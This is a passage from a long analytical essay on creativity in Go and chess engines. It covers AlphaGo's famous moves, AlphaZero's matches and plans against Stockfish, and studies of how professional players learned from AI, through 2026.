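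Later programs need less search than AlphaGo did to find the move. A recent KataGo network, which learned through self-play, gives it a probability of about 25 per cent before any search, making it one of the network's top candidates.

### Lee's move 78

Lee won the fourth game, on 13 March, with a surprising move of his own. Playing White, he followed a plan he had been trying since the second game. Commentary in the American Go E-Journal calls this style amashi, in which a player takes territory early, lets the opponent build a large framework in the rest of the board, and then invades it. Lee invaded with move 78, a stone wedged between black stones in the centre.

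AlphaGo answered badly. DeepMind reported during the game that the program's estimate of its chance of winning was about 70 per cent at move 79 and collapsed only around move 87. AlphaGo then played a series of poor moves and eventually resigned.

Canaan and colleagues report that AlphaGo's network rated move 78 about as unlikely as move 37, at close to one in ten million. Other accounts give 1 in 10,000 for both. The low rating probably affected the two moves differently. AlphaGo's search used the same formula to choose its opponent's replies as its own moves. Move 37 was an option in the current position, where every simulation began, so its bonus could keep growing. An unlikely reply several moves ahead belongs to a position that the search may have visited only 1,000 times, where its bonus is less than 0.02. The search could easily have neglected move 78 until Lee played it.

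Later analysis supports move 37 more strongly than move 78, although the imitating network rated them similarly and both are known as strokes of genius. Stronger engines find an answer to move 78 that would have kept Black ahead, so the wedge worked because AlphaGo replied wrongly. It may still have been Lee's best practical chance, since White was already losing. Move 37 was good even against the best reply.

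### The corner sequences of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo first learned from human games, so its novel moves might have depended on what it had copied. AlphaGo Zero removes that possibility because it started from random play. In its first three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, using 1,600 simulations for each move. Silver and colleagues recorded when particular corner sequences first appeared in these games and which ones the program played most often at each stage.

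After three hours the program tried greedily to capture stones, as human beginners do. At 10 hours its most frequent corner sequence was still weak. By 19 hours its games showed an understanding of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. It also arrived at five joseki (standard corner sequences) that human professionals use. At 47 hours it most often played a common professional sequence that starts with a 3-3 invasion, a stone placed on the third line from both edges, underneath an opponent's corner stone. Later it switched to a variation of this sequence that professionals had not known.

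Silver says in the interview that over time the program discovered all the joseki that humans played. The published timeline shows only five, so it supports a narrower claim. Even five are significant, because they show that the program found human joseki independently and dropped some of them after playing them in its own games.

AlphaGo Zero also learned parts of the game in a different order from humans. Ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board, are among the first things beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to predict human moves. This network predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. They take this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero had learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

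361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns* gives an example from an opening in which Black has stones along the lower side. White usually approaches with a keima, a loose move shaped like a knight's move in chess. In two games against the version that had beaten Lee, AlphaGo Zero instead played directly against a black stone. White's stones were soon safe, but Black became stronger towards the centre and upper side, though with some weak points. The choice depended on the whole board, so AlphaGo Zero's choices do not show that the joseki it dropped are bad. A program that always plays for the best result will abandon a sequence that is only slightly worse than another.

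Search contributed much of the strength behind these choices. After a longer training run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. Without search, its network rated only 3,055. That was below the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee but close to the 3,144 of the version that beat Fan Hui, both of which used search. By then, the network stored much of what a 2015 program had to compute during a game.

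### Who or what was creative

Silver regards this process as creative in itself. Self-play constantly tries small variations, keeps those that work, and builds on them. He calls the successful variations "micro discoveries" and argues that millions of them eventually add up to ideas that people have never had. The joseki timeline fits this description well, since it shows gradual changes in preference and nothing in it requires a sudden insight.

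Someone could object that this account makes any successful optimisation creative, including a program that improves the shape of a pipe by trying thousands of slightly different curves. Silver could accept that and still point to a difference in the results. Dharna and colleagues use AlphaGo as evidence that learning from rewards can produce new knowledge, not just reproduce known play efficiently. Move 37 and the new joseki support this claim, at least for Go, because they are new and good and did not come from human game records. In Boden's terms they are exploratory creativity, whatever one thinks of the process behind them.

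When the *Washington Post* asked experts about move 37, the AI researcher Pedro Domingos considered it creative, whereas the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan attributed it to clever programming, as Canaan and colleagues recount. The selection formula partly supports Kaplan, because people chose the constant $c$, which controls how far the program strays from human habits. Had they set it to 1 instead of 5, the search would have needed about a million visits before first trying the unlikely move in the example, 20 times as many as with 5.

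Although DeepMind's staff chose how widely AlphaGo searched, they did not know that a shoulder hit on the fifth line was good in that position, and some of them spent the next hour or two trying to work out why AlphaGo had played it. The programmers deserve credit for a method that could discover such moves, but it would be odd to credit them with the discovery itself, just as a teacher is not the author of a former student's proof.

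The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, as summarised by Canaan and colleagues, argues that even AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero combined learning with knowledge that people had built in, including the idea of tree search and the rules of the game, which the systems could not have learned for themselves. He also notes that they cannot cope with a variation of the game without further training.

The philosopher Marta Halina reaches a mixed verdict in *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021). She applies the standards that comparative psychologists use to decide whether an animal has solved a problem creatively. One important element is scenario building, in which the animal works through possible actions and their outcomes before it acts. Halina argues that AlphaGo does this through Monte Carlo tree search. On her account, Kaplan's "clever programming" need not exclude creativity, because the procedure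 the programmers wrote is a form of scenario building.

AlphaGo also lacked generality across domains. A creative problem solver can use what it learned in one setting to deal with a different one. Every scenario AlphaGo built was a sequence of Go moves, and it could build them only because people had given it the rules. A person who learns from Go that giving up territory for influence can be worthwhile might try a similar trade in another game, but AlphaGo had no means of applying the lesson outside Go.

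## AlphaZero's chess plans and the matches that showed them

Move 37 may have helped AlphaGo partly by leading Lee into unfamiliar positions. AlphaZero's chess games provide a harder test, because its main opponent was the engine Stockfish, which doesn't tire or lose its nerve. Chess engines had been far stronger than any person for years when DeepMind applied its method to chess, so a plan that beat Stockfish had to withstand much deeper calculation than any grandmaster could do.

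### The 2017 match and its critics

DeepMind announced the first match in December 2017. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Twenty-five of the wins came with the white pieces, which move first. Both programs had a fixed one minute per move.

ChessBase (2017) collected the objections. Tord Romstad of the Stockfish team pointed out that a fixed minute per move made useless the large amount of code his program had for deciding when to spend extra time on a critical move. He added that DeepMind had not used the newest version and had run it on an unusual, untested set-up. Stockfish also lacked an opening book (a stored library of good opening moves) and endgame tablebases (which list the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left). DeepMind published only ten of the games, all AlphaZero wins. According to *Google's AlphaZero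 Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" because of the missing book, although he doubted that a book would have changed the winner.

AlphaZero looked more beatable when it had to start from openings it hadn't chosen. DeepMind had the two programs play 100 games from each of the 12 most popular human openings. AlphaZero came out ahead in every opening, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, count 24 losses in those 1,200 games. Playing Black in one line of the Sicilian Defence, it won three games and lost seven.

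### The second match

In December 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reported a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish under new conditions, with Stockfish's settings now following those of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading engine tournament. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) describes the set-up in more detail.

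| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's memory for analysed positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tablebases | No | Yes |
| Opening book | No | In an additional match |
| Newest Stockfish version | No | In an additional match |
| Games released | 10 | 210 |
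| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |

AlphaZero also won the additional matches. When Stockfish used an opening book, it won a substantial number of games as White. Silver and colleagues attribute some of those losses to the small amount of randomness they added to AlphaZero's opening moves to keep the same games from repeating.

The margin shrank, however. If $s$ is a player's share of the points, with half a point for a draw, the standard rating formula gives a lead of

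$$400\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}$$

AlphaZero scored 64 per cent in the first match, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, and 57.45 per cent in the second, which corresponds to about 52. The fairer conditions probably explain part of the difference. Longer thinking time also produces more draws. In *Game Changer*, a book about AlphaZero's chess (Sadler and Regan, 2019), the DeepMind engineer Matthew Lai says that 70 to 80 per cent of its fast games against itself late in training were draws, and more than 90 per cent at tournament speed.

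The second match dealt with the complaints about time, memory, opening book and Stockfish version, but the hardware remains hard to compare. Silver and colleagues ran each program on the kind of machine it was designed for. AlphaZero had four of Google's specialised chips, each roughly as fast as a high-end commercial graphics card. DeepMind also organised both matches. The best independent check comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that volunteers built on AlphaZero's published design. It beat Stockfish 106–94 in a public final in 2020, as *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* reports, which shows that the method's success was real, though the lead in that final was narrow.

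AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching about a thousandth as many positions per second. It still won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long as AlphaZero. If AlphaZero's play was "only a finer search", it was finer in how it chose which lines to examine and how it judged the positions at the end of them.

### How each program weighed a position

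In symbols, Stockfish 8's weighted sum of features $\phi_i$, with weights $w_i$, gave a position $s$ the score

$$v(s) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

In such a sum, other advantages can already offset a deficit in material (the pieces each side has left). Sadler and Regan break down one sample position in which White was 52 units behind on material and 79 ahead on king safety. The total across all features was −8, which is close to level.

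A sum, however, treats each factor separately. If it deducts one and a half pawns for a queen that has almost nowhere to go, it deducts the same amount whether the rest of the board is quiet or enemy pieces are closing in on the king. Lai explains that traditional engines had to give such factors low weights because the engines applied them in almost every position, including those where they hardly mattered. AlphaZero's value network can combine factors, so a shut-in queen might matter little in one position and lose the game in another.

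AlphaZero averaged over many lines, while Stockfish relied on the single best one. Sadler and Regan hypothesize that this averaging shaped AlphaZero's style by steering it towards positions with many good continuations, before any single one won by force.

### Three recurring plans

For their book, English grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Women's International Master Natasha Regan studied thousands of AlphaZero's games, many of them unpublished at the time. DeepMind supplied the games and helped check the book, so it is not an independent audit, but readers can replay every game printed in it.

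AlphaZero's best-known plan was to advance the rook's pawn. Chess notation letters the columns a to h from White's left and numbers the rows 1 to 8 from White's side, so White's rightmost pawn starts on h2. AlphaZero often pushed it to h4, h5 and even h6. A black king that has castled on that side usually stands on g8, and a white pawn on h6 stops it from moving to g7. Once Black's g-pawn has moved forward, no black pawn can capture the pawn on h6, and the king may stay cramped for the rest of the game. Beginners learn not to push the pawns in front of their own castled king, but AlphaZero often did so with this pawn.

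AlphaZero had White in eight of the ten games published in 2017. It moved its h-pawn to h4 or further in all eight, and the pawn reached h6 in three. DeepMind selected these games, so they illustrate the plan but do not show how often it occurred or succeeded. Leela's games contain similar advanced pawns, which spectators of engine tournaments nicknamed "fawn pawns". The similarity suggests that the method of learning leads to the plan quite reliably.

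AlphaZero also gave up material to keep its pieces active over the long term. In an ordinary combination, a player sacrifices a piece and can calculate how to win back more than it was worth. AlphaZero often made sacrifices with no definite point at which it would regain the material. In a game that Sadler and Regan call "Exactly how to attack", it gave up two pawns on the king's side and kept both its bishops. It then forced open the centre to clear diagonals for the bishops, although Sadler had expected it to line up its pieces on the columns where the pawns had stood.

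Restricting the opponent's pieces could matter more than material even with few pieces left. In "Endgame class", AlphaZero, playing Black, had an advanced pawn on a3 that Sadler considered one of its strongest assets. It let Stockfish's knight take that pawn while it pushed its pawns on the other side to g3 and h4, where they hemmed in White's king. When Stockfish resigned, its king was still in the corner, its knight was on a square that looked good but was useless, and it could not stop a black pawn from becoming a queen.

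### One game, move by move

In "Risky rooks", from the 2017 match, AlphaZero played White and combined all three plans. DeepMind released no engine evaluations with the game, so the table uses the conventional piece values: one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen.

| After move | What had happened | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | White had let Black win a pawn in the centre | 37 | 38 |
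| 42 | White's rook's pawn had reached h6 | 27 | 28 |
| 44 | Black's queen had taken a second pawn | 26 | 28 |
| 47 | White had given up a rook for a knight | 21 | 25 |
| 57 | Black had given up the queen for a rook | 16 | 14 |

AlphaZero got active pieces in return for the pawn it lost in the opening. By move 29 it had rooks on d6 and f6, deep among Black's pawns, and a pawn on e5 protected both. It then began advancing its h-pawn, playing h4 on move 31 and h5 on move 36. Its queen was on h6, so it retreated the queen on move 40 and played the pawn to h6 on move 42.

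Black's queen took the pawn on e5 on move 44. AlphaZero attacked the queen with a rook, and it retreated to the corner square h8. Sadler and Regan report that their engines chose the same odd-looking retreat after at least six hours of analysis. AlphaZero then gave up one rook for Black's last knight, placed the other on f6 and brought its queen to f4. Black's king now had no legal move, and Black's queen could only move to g7, where the h-pawn would take it, or capture the rook on f6, which White's queen guarded.

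Black was now four points ahead by the conventional count, but five behind if Black's trapped queen is left out. AlphaZero advanced another pawn to protect the rook, which freed AlphaZero's own queen to move elsewhere. Black eventually had to give up its queen for the rook, and Stockfish resigned on move 60.

Silver and colleagues set Stockfish to resign once its evaluation had been at least nine pawns below zero for ten consecutive moves. Given when it resigned, it must have rated its position as hopeless from about move 51. It was still ahead on material then, so its search could evidently find the damage to come. The two programs must have disagreed earlier, while White's compensation for the missing pawns was still too many moves away for Stockfish to calculate in full.

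### Precedents from earlier masters

All three ideas have human precedents, and Sadler and Regan print some of them. In 2007 the teenage Magnus Carlsen, later world champion, played White against Vasily Ivanchuk. He pushed his rook's pawn to h4 and h5, then advanced a central pawn to e5, restricting the bishop that guarded Black's king. When Ivanchuk moved a pawn to stop an attack on the king, Carlsen switched his queen back to the other side of the board and soon won a piece. In 2011 Kiril Georgiev gained a clear advantage against Ivan Bukavshin by pushing the same pawn from the same opening position.

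An even earlier example of restricting a piece comes from a 2000 game between Judit Polgar, then one of the world's elite players, and Laurent Fressinet. Polgar moved her queen to f6, where it confined both the black king and the rook next to it in the corner, much as AlphaZero later confined Stockfish's queen. She thought for a long time and considered two rook moves that did not work before finding the idea. Fressinet resigned three moves later.

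Such parallels show that strong players had these ideas, but not that they used them often. Commentators also likened AlphaZero's style to that of human players. Sadler compared its games to the lost notebooks of a great attacking player such as Alexander Alekhine, a world champion of the 1920s to 1940s. Garry Kasparov, world champion from 1985 to 2000, was pleased to find a dynamic style "much like my own". AlphaZero was not trained on either player's games, so the resemblance suggests that these attacking methods suit chess and are not only a matter of taste.

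### Familiar openings and no secret shortcut

AlphaZero also rediscovered much of what cautious players knew. In its training games, it frequently played all 12 of the popular openings in DeepMind's study. People had played each of these more than 100,000 times in one online database. Lai adds that AlphaZero often dropped human variations later because it found ways to refute them. "Refute" may be too strong a word here, as it may be for the joseki that AlphaGo Zero dropped.

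Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that AlphaZero was so strong that all the world's grandmasters together could not have matched it, yet it found no secret way to win and no attack that could not be defended against. It controlled the centre, protected its king and gained space, as people do, but more consistently. In their view, the main lessons for human players were to push the h-pawn a little more often and to be less afraid of sacrificing pawns to restrict the opponent. By contrast, *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) records a widespread feeling among chess players that AlphaZero had understood aspects of the game that everyone had overlooked.

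The published games support Allyn-Feuer and Sanders on the facts. But AlphaZero's failure to find a shortcut is weaker evidence about inventive capacity than they suggest, because chess may not contain one. Many experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, and AlphaZero's games against itself ended in draws more often as it improved. If they are right, no player, however inventive, could find an opening that wins by force. Likewise, people had tested the main openings for centuries, so a strong newcomer would probably rediscover that many of them were good.

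### New moves, new plans and new weights

A new move is a single choice that experts had not considered in that position. The chess games contain no clear counterpart to AlphaGo's move 37. AlphaZero had no network that imitated people, so nobody can estimate how likely a person was to play its moves, as was done for move 37 (1 in 10,000). Its own network often gave a reasonable probability to moves that surprised people. When AlphaZero broke open the centre in "Exactly how to attack", for instance, the network gave the decisive pawn move a probability of 10 per cent, behind three other moves. After a search of just 64 positions, the pawn move had an expected score of 87 per cent, while the bishop move that the network had rated most probable had 60 per cent.

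A plan is new if its moves serve a purpose nobody had pursued in that way. The evidence that AlphaZero found such plans in chess is mixed. The strategy in "Endgame class" completely surprised Sadler, a top grandmaster who already knew AlphaZero's style. But one expert's surprise can't show that nobody had ever played like this, and the historical parallels he draws make such novelty doubtful for AlphaZero's plans in general. AlphaZero may have departed more sharply from human play in shogi. Yoshiharu Habu, one of the game's greatest players, told Silver and colleagues that AlphaZero sometimes moved its king to the centre of the board, against shogi theory.

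Most of what the chess games show is a new weighing, which gives familiar factors different importance. Players already knew that a cramped king is a weakness and that activity can be worth a pawn. AlphaZero acted on these principles in positions where most experts and engines would have kept the pawn, and Sadler observed the same style across a wide range of openings. Later studies of its network fit this reading. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that the network represents many human concepts, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) suggests that it gives importance to different concepts than people do in a given position.

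This new weighing matters because a player's weights determine which plans the player considers at all. Someone who values a pawn too highly will dismiss a sound sacrifice before calculating it. In Wiggins's terms, AlphaZero explored the same space with a different technique, and it reached good plans that other players had mostly passed over.

### Engines after AlphaZero

If AlphaZero's advantage lay largely in its evaluation, a conventional engine should improve a great deal once it has a learned evaluation. Stockfish's developers have since tried something close to this. By mid-2020, Stockfish had already caught up while still using a handwritten evaluation. It beat Leela 53.5–46.5 in the final of TCEC's 18th season, as *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes. That September, the developers released version 12, which added a small neural network that runs quickly on ordinary processors.

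The effect was large. In the ratings of the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish 12 is 168 points above version 11 in the fastest games and 90 points above it in the slowest. The previous update had added 29 and 47 points respectively. Other changes may have contributed, but the larger gain in fast games is consistent with better judgement mattering most when there is little time to calculate. In 2024 the developers removed the handwritten evaluation altogether, according to the release notes for Stockfish 16.1.

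Today's Stockfish therefore combines alpha-beta search with a learned evaluation. It can examine more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, according to the notes for Stockfish 18. AlphaZero has indirectly influenced its evaluation, because the developers use data from Leela, as the notes for Stockfish 16 acknowledge. Leela still follows AlphaZero's design, using a tree search that relies on a larger network and examines far fewer positions than Stockfish does.

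Stockfish has the better recent record. It beat Leela 57.5–42.5 in the TCEC final of 2025, with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws, according to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Its percentage was almost exactly the same as AlphaZero's against Stockfish in 2018, but the two results are not directly comparable. The African Chess Confederation explains that top engines now draw so often from normal positions that organisers start the games from openings that strongly favour one side and have each engine play both sides.

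In April 2026 Stockfish won the next final 59–41 against another engine, Reckless, and Leela did not qualify. Leela had still scored 50 per cent against Stockfish in that season's few qualifying games, according to *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), a forum discussion. It had also finished a point ahead of Stockfish 17 in an earlier TCEC tournament, according to Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7*. Stockfish 19, released later in 2026, rated up to 44 points higher than its predecessor in the developers' own tests. The strongest chess therefore does not require AlphaZero's kind of search, but both leading designs now depend on a learned evaluation.

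## What professional players took over from the machines

Stockfish's developers could build a learned evaluation into their program, but people had to learn from the new engines more slowly, by studying their moves and trying them in their own games. Fan Hui, the first professional to lose to AlphaGo, told *Wired* that the matches made him see Go completely differently. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that his world ranking then rose steeply. One player's career proves little, but professional Go has decades of complete game records, so researchers can compare how people played before and after AlphaGo.

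### Seventy years of professional moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each decision, KataGo simulated 10,000 game patterns and estimated the chance of winning, $W$, after the professional's move and after the move KataGo itself preferred. The researchers turned the difference into a Decision Quality Index:

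$$\text{DQI} = 100 - (W_{\text{KataGo's move}} - W_{\text{player's move}})$$

If KataGo estimates a 52 per cent chance of winning with its own move and 47 per cent with the professional's, the professional's move scores 95. A move that matches KataGo's scores 100, and about 40 per cent of the professionals' moves matched. KataGo has blind spots, but it is so much stronger than any professional that its estimates are a reasonable measure of a move's quality.

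Shin and colleagues measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence no earlier game in the database contained. Their Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game that leaves the recorded sequences at move 10 scores 50. They used 60 because they studied only the first 60 moves of each game, where earlier work by two of them had found most of the learning from AI.

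The quality of professional Go players' decisions changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won its matches and other superhuman programs appeared. Novelty had tended to fall as more games were recorded, because players needed more moves to reach a sequence nobody had played. After the programs arrived, players began to leave the recorded sequences earlier.

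Shin and colleagues then tested whether the two changes went together, with a regression of this form:

$$\text{DQI} = \beta_1\,\text{After} + \beta_2\,\text{New} + \beta_3\,(\text{After} \times \text{New}) + \text{controls}$$

"After" is 1 for moves played since the arrival of superhuman AI, and "New" is 1 for the move that first made a game's sequence new. The controls allow for differences between players and between stages of the game. The estimates were $\beta_1 = 0.60$, $\beta_2 = -0.61$ and $\beta_3 = 0.52$. Added up, they give the average quality of each kind of move, relative to an ordinary move before superhuman AI:

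| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Leaving the known sequences used to lower professionals' chance of winning by more than half a percentage point, and now lowers it by about a tenth of a point. The regression shows only that new moves nearly caught up with familiar ones in quality, although Scientific American reported that they had become better.

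Shin and colleagues suggest that greater novelty may explain part of the general improvement. The direct effect must be small, because only one of the 60 moves they studied in each game is the first new move. An extra gain of 0.52 on that move adds less than 0.01 to the average, compared with an overall gain of about 0.6. Novelty could still help indirectly if players who leave the known sequences then choose better moves. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that AI improved decisions by increasing novelty.

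### Memory or understanding

Shin and colleagues argue that memorising the engines' moves can't fully explain why professionals improved. When they removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining 60 per cent showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 about 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence with no precedent. Replies also improved when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's choice, which should have taken both players out of any line they had memorised.

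The researchers also tested whether copying from AI explained the increase in novelty. New moves came earlier in the game even when they differed from KataGo's choice. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the database, dated just before superhuman AI arrived, so that any whole sequences professionals had copied from such games would no longer count as new. The increase in novelty hardly changed.

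In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale objects that these tests suit chess better than Go. Chess players memorise whole-board positions, while Go players memorise joseki, which are sequences for a single corner, and early in the game the corners hardly affect one another. A player who knew 20 sequences for each of the four corners could combine them in 160,000 ways, more than enough to produce a new whole-board position in almost every game without playing an unfamiliar move.

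The blog describes a practice game that differed from every game in a database of 80,000 by move 7, though the players had memorised every move through move 36 in its local setting. The finding about moves 21 to 50 is therefore weak evidence against memorisation. The test with 600,000 added moves is also weak evidence, because they amount to only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves each.

The other tests have a similar weakness. tuesdaybornwhale points out that early in a game there are usually more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and that strong players know many of the moves the engine ranks below its first choice. A professional who departs from KataGo's top move may therefore still be playing from memory, and so may the opponent who replies.

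The objection is convincing on these points. Its larger claim is that AI has had a minimal effect on how well people play. A Go game that runs to the end lasts about 240 moves, and the first 60 rarely decide it. The earlier study by Shin's group found improvement only in those 60 moves. tuesdaybornwhale interprets this to mean that players copy the engines' openings without understanding them well enough to play better later, when the game is usually decided.

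The size of the gain fits that reading. On tuesdaybornwhale's home computer, lowering the points White receives for moving second from 7.5 to 6.5 cuts White's chance of winning on an empty board from 60 to 44 per cent. One point of territory is therefore worth about 16 percentage points early in an even game. At that rate, an improvement of 0.6 percentage points a move adds up to roughly one point of territory over a player's first 30 moves. Opponents have improved as well, so the advantage largely cancels out.

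Players may still have learned something about the later game, even though no gain was measured after move 60. A player whose chance of winning is already down to 10 per cent can't lose another 15 percentage points, however bad the next move is. As tuesdaybornwhale notes, a measure based on the chance of winning exaggerates early mistakes compared with late ones. The blog treats this as a minor flaw, since it matters less when researchers compare moves at the same stage. But it also makes progress in the later game harder to detect, because many positions are already lopsided by then. The records also stop in 2021, four years after strong engines became widely available, and understanding may take longer to spread than corner sequences.

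Evidence that the engines caused the early improvement is stronger. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reviews a Go study which found that decision quality stayed fairly stable until a free engine came out in early 2017. AlphaGo's games against Lee had been public for most of a year by then. Quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, about two points above its earlier level. Younger players gained most. In another study, Korean professionals who had no access to the new engines during military service did not improve significantly, while their colleagues with access did.

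The timing suggests that players gained more from an engine they could consult about any position than from a few published games. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* also describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program like AlphaGo Zero. Researchers would struggle to repeat the military comparison because engines are now ubiquitous in serious study, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*.

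A professional who memorises a joseki, or corner sequence, from KataGo and wins with it has adopted KataGo's find, even if nobody can explain why it works. It remains uncertain how far people can use such finds in positions they have not studied.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

A match in July 2026 tested that ability. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, ten years after AlphaGo beat Lee. He had a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, so two black stones were on the board before KataGo made the first move. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose this handicap because he thought people could not beat AI on even terms and that three stones would give him the advantage.

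The time limits also favoured Shin Jin-seo. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

In the first game, KataGo's second move was an approach from three spaces away, where people would normally come closer or extend along the side. Shin Jin-seo later said that the move may have lost KataGo about a point, but that it made a month of his preparation useless. He resigned after 245 moves. If his estimate is right, the move was slightly bad but helped KataGo because it was unfamiliar.

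Shin Jin-seo's second game against KataGo began with a joseki of more than 50 moves, one of the long corner sequences that players have learned from engines since AlphaGo. Korea JoongAng Daily credits KataGo with starting it, whereas Yangcheng Evening News reports that Shin chose it. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that KataGo invaded the corner at the 3-3 point and Shin answered with a complicated variation when a simpler one was available, which is compatible with both accounts. The two sides played 53 moves in about five minutes, less than six seconds each, so Shin was probably playing most of his from memory.

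Shin Jin-seo used a memorised joseki to carry out his own plan. The joseki settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to make up its 18-point deficit. KataGo still caught up gradually, and a fight broke out in the centre. Shin had promised before the match to avoid fighting, but with time left on his clock he used move 102 to cut a large white group in two. This decisive choice came well after move 60, in a position that no joseki covered. His displayed chance of winning dipped to 89 per cent at one stage, and he won by 4.5 points.

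He won the third game by 11.5 points, and his displayed chance of winning never fell below 95 per cent. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult. Nobody with only the Go knowledge of 2016 played KataGo under these conditions, so Park's comparison is an expert's judgement that can no longer be tested.

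Three games are also too few to show how strong Shin Jin-seo is against KataGo. Lantz reports in *go lives* that the program FineArt wins about 90 per cent of its games against professionals on an online server, played with the same handicap at a minute a move. A player with a 10 per cent chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 3 per cent of the time. That rises to 22 per cent for a player with a 30 per cent chance in each game, and to 50 per cent for one with an even chance. The result suggests that Shin Jin-seo did better than most professionals do in casual games, but a player who would usually lose such a match could also have achieved it.

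"I still can't say with confidence that I can consistently beat KataGo," he said of playing with a two-stone handicap. He also did not think his win compared with Lee's one win against AlphaGo, which Lee played without a handicap.

### Carlsen's year with AlphaZero

Chess players had no access to AlphaZero itself and could study only the games that DeepMind released. The first ten appeared in December 2017, during a leading tournament in London. Peter Heine Nielsen, who led Magnus Carlsen's team of analysts, recalls that the team could only go on preparing with Stockfish. In *When Magnus met AlphaZero*, Nielsen (2019) dates the real change to January 2019, when Sadler and Regan's book published many more games and explained the plans behind them. By June, Carlsen, then world champion, described himself as "a very different player in terms of style". He credited both AlphaZero and the Russian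 grandmaster Daniil Dubov.

Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta examined the influence more formally in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas*. They treat AlphaZero's arrival as an exogenous shock, a sudden change from outside the chess world, and ask what the best players did afterwards. AlphaZero suits this approach because it learned without human games, so it did not copy its ideas from those players. They conclude that Carlsen, who holds the highest classical rating in history, learned and adopted new ideas from it, and that some other players may have done the same.

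It is hard to define an adopted idea in chess. Marginal Revolution notes that players already liked pushing the rook's pawn before AlphaZero, so one more game in which Carlsen pushed it would not show where he got the plan. A lasting increase in how often he pushed it, starting when AlphaZero's games came out, would be better evidence, and a rare move in the same position where AlphaZero had played it would be stronger still.

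Carlsen also spoke about what influenced his play, but there is no such testimony from most of his rivals. Another player who began pushing the same pawn in 2019 might have learned it from AlphaZero, Leela or Carlsen. All the players could read the same games and the same book, so there was no comparison group like the Korean professionals on military service. In 2023, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, which also describes an experiment in teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters, still called the questions about adoption preliminary.

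Carlsen used the plan against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov at Stavanger in 2019. Playing White, he chose a bishop move on move 7 that DeepMind's 2017 paper had listed as AlphaZero's preference. Black's queen took a pawn on a2 on move 11. Carlsen had just castled kingside, but he pushed the pawn in front of his king to h4, h5 and h6 on moves 13 to 15. Black's bishop retreated to the corner square h8, next to Black's king, and Carlsen blocked the bishop's diagonal with a pawn on e5.

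After that, the black king on g8 had no move. Its own pieces and pawns occupied every neighbouring square except g7, which White's h-pawn guarded. If Black advanced the f-pawn to free the position, White could often answer with a dangerous check along the diagonal leading to g8. Nielsen considers Black strategically lost at this point, even though Black had an extra pawn and faced no immediate threat. Mamedyarov still drew after 46 moves.

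Two months earlier, the same players had reached a position in which Mamedyarov could have pushed his own h-pawn to h3. He exchanged it instead, and neither the commentators nor the players mentioned the push. Nielsen takes this as a sign that the plan had not yet caught on. Stockfish initially rates the push as bad, but after more analysis it rates the position as equal.

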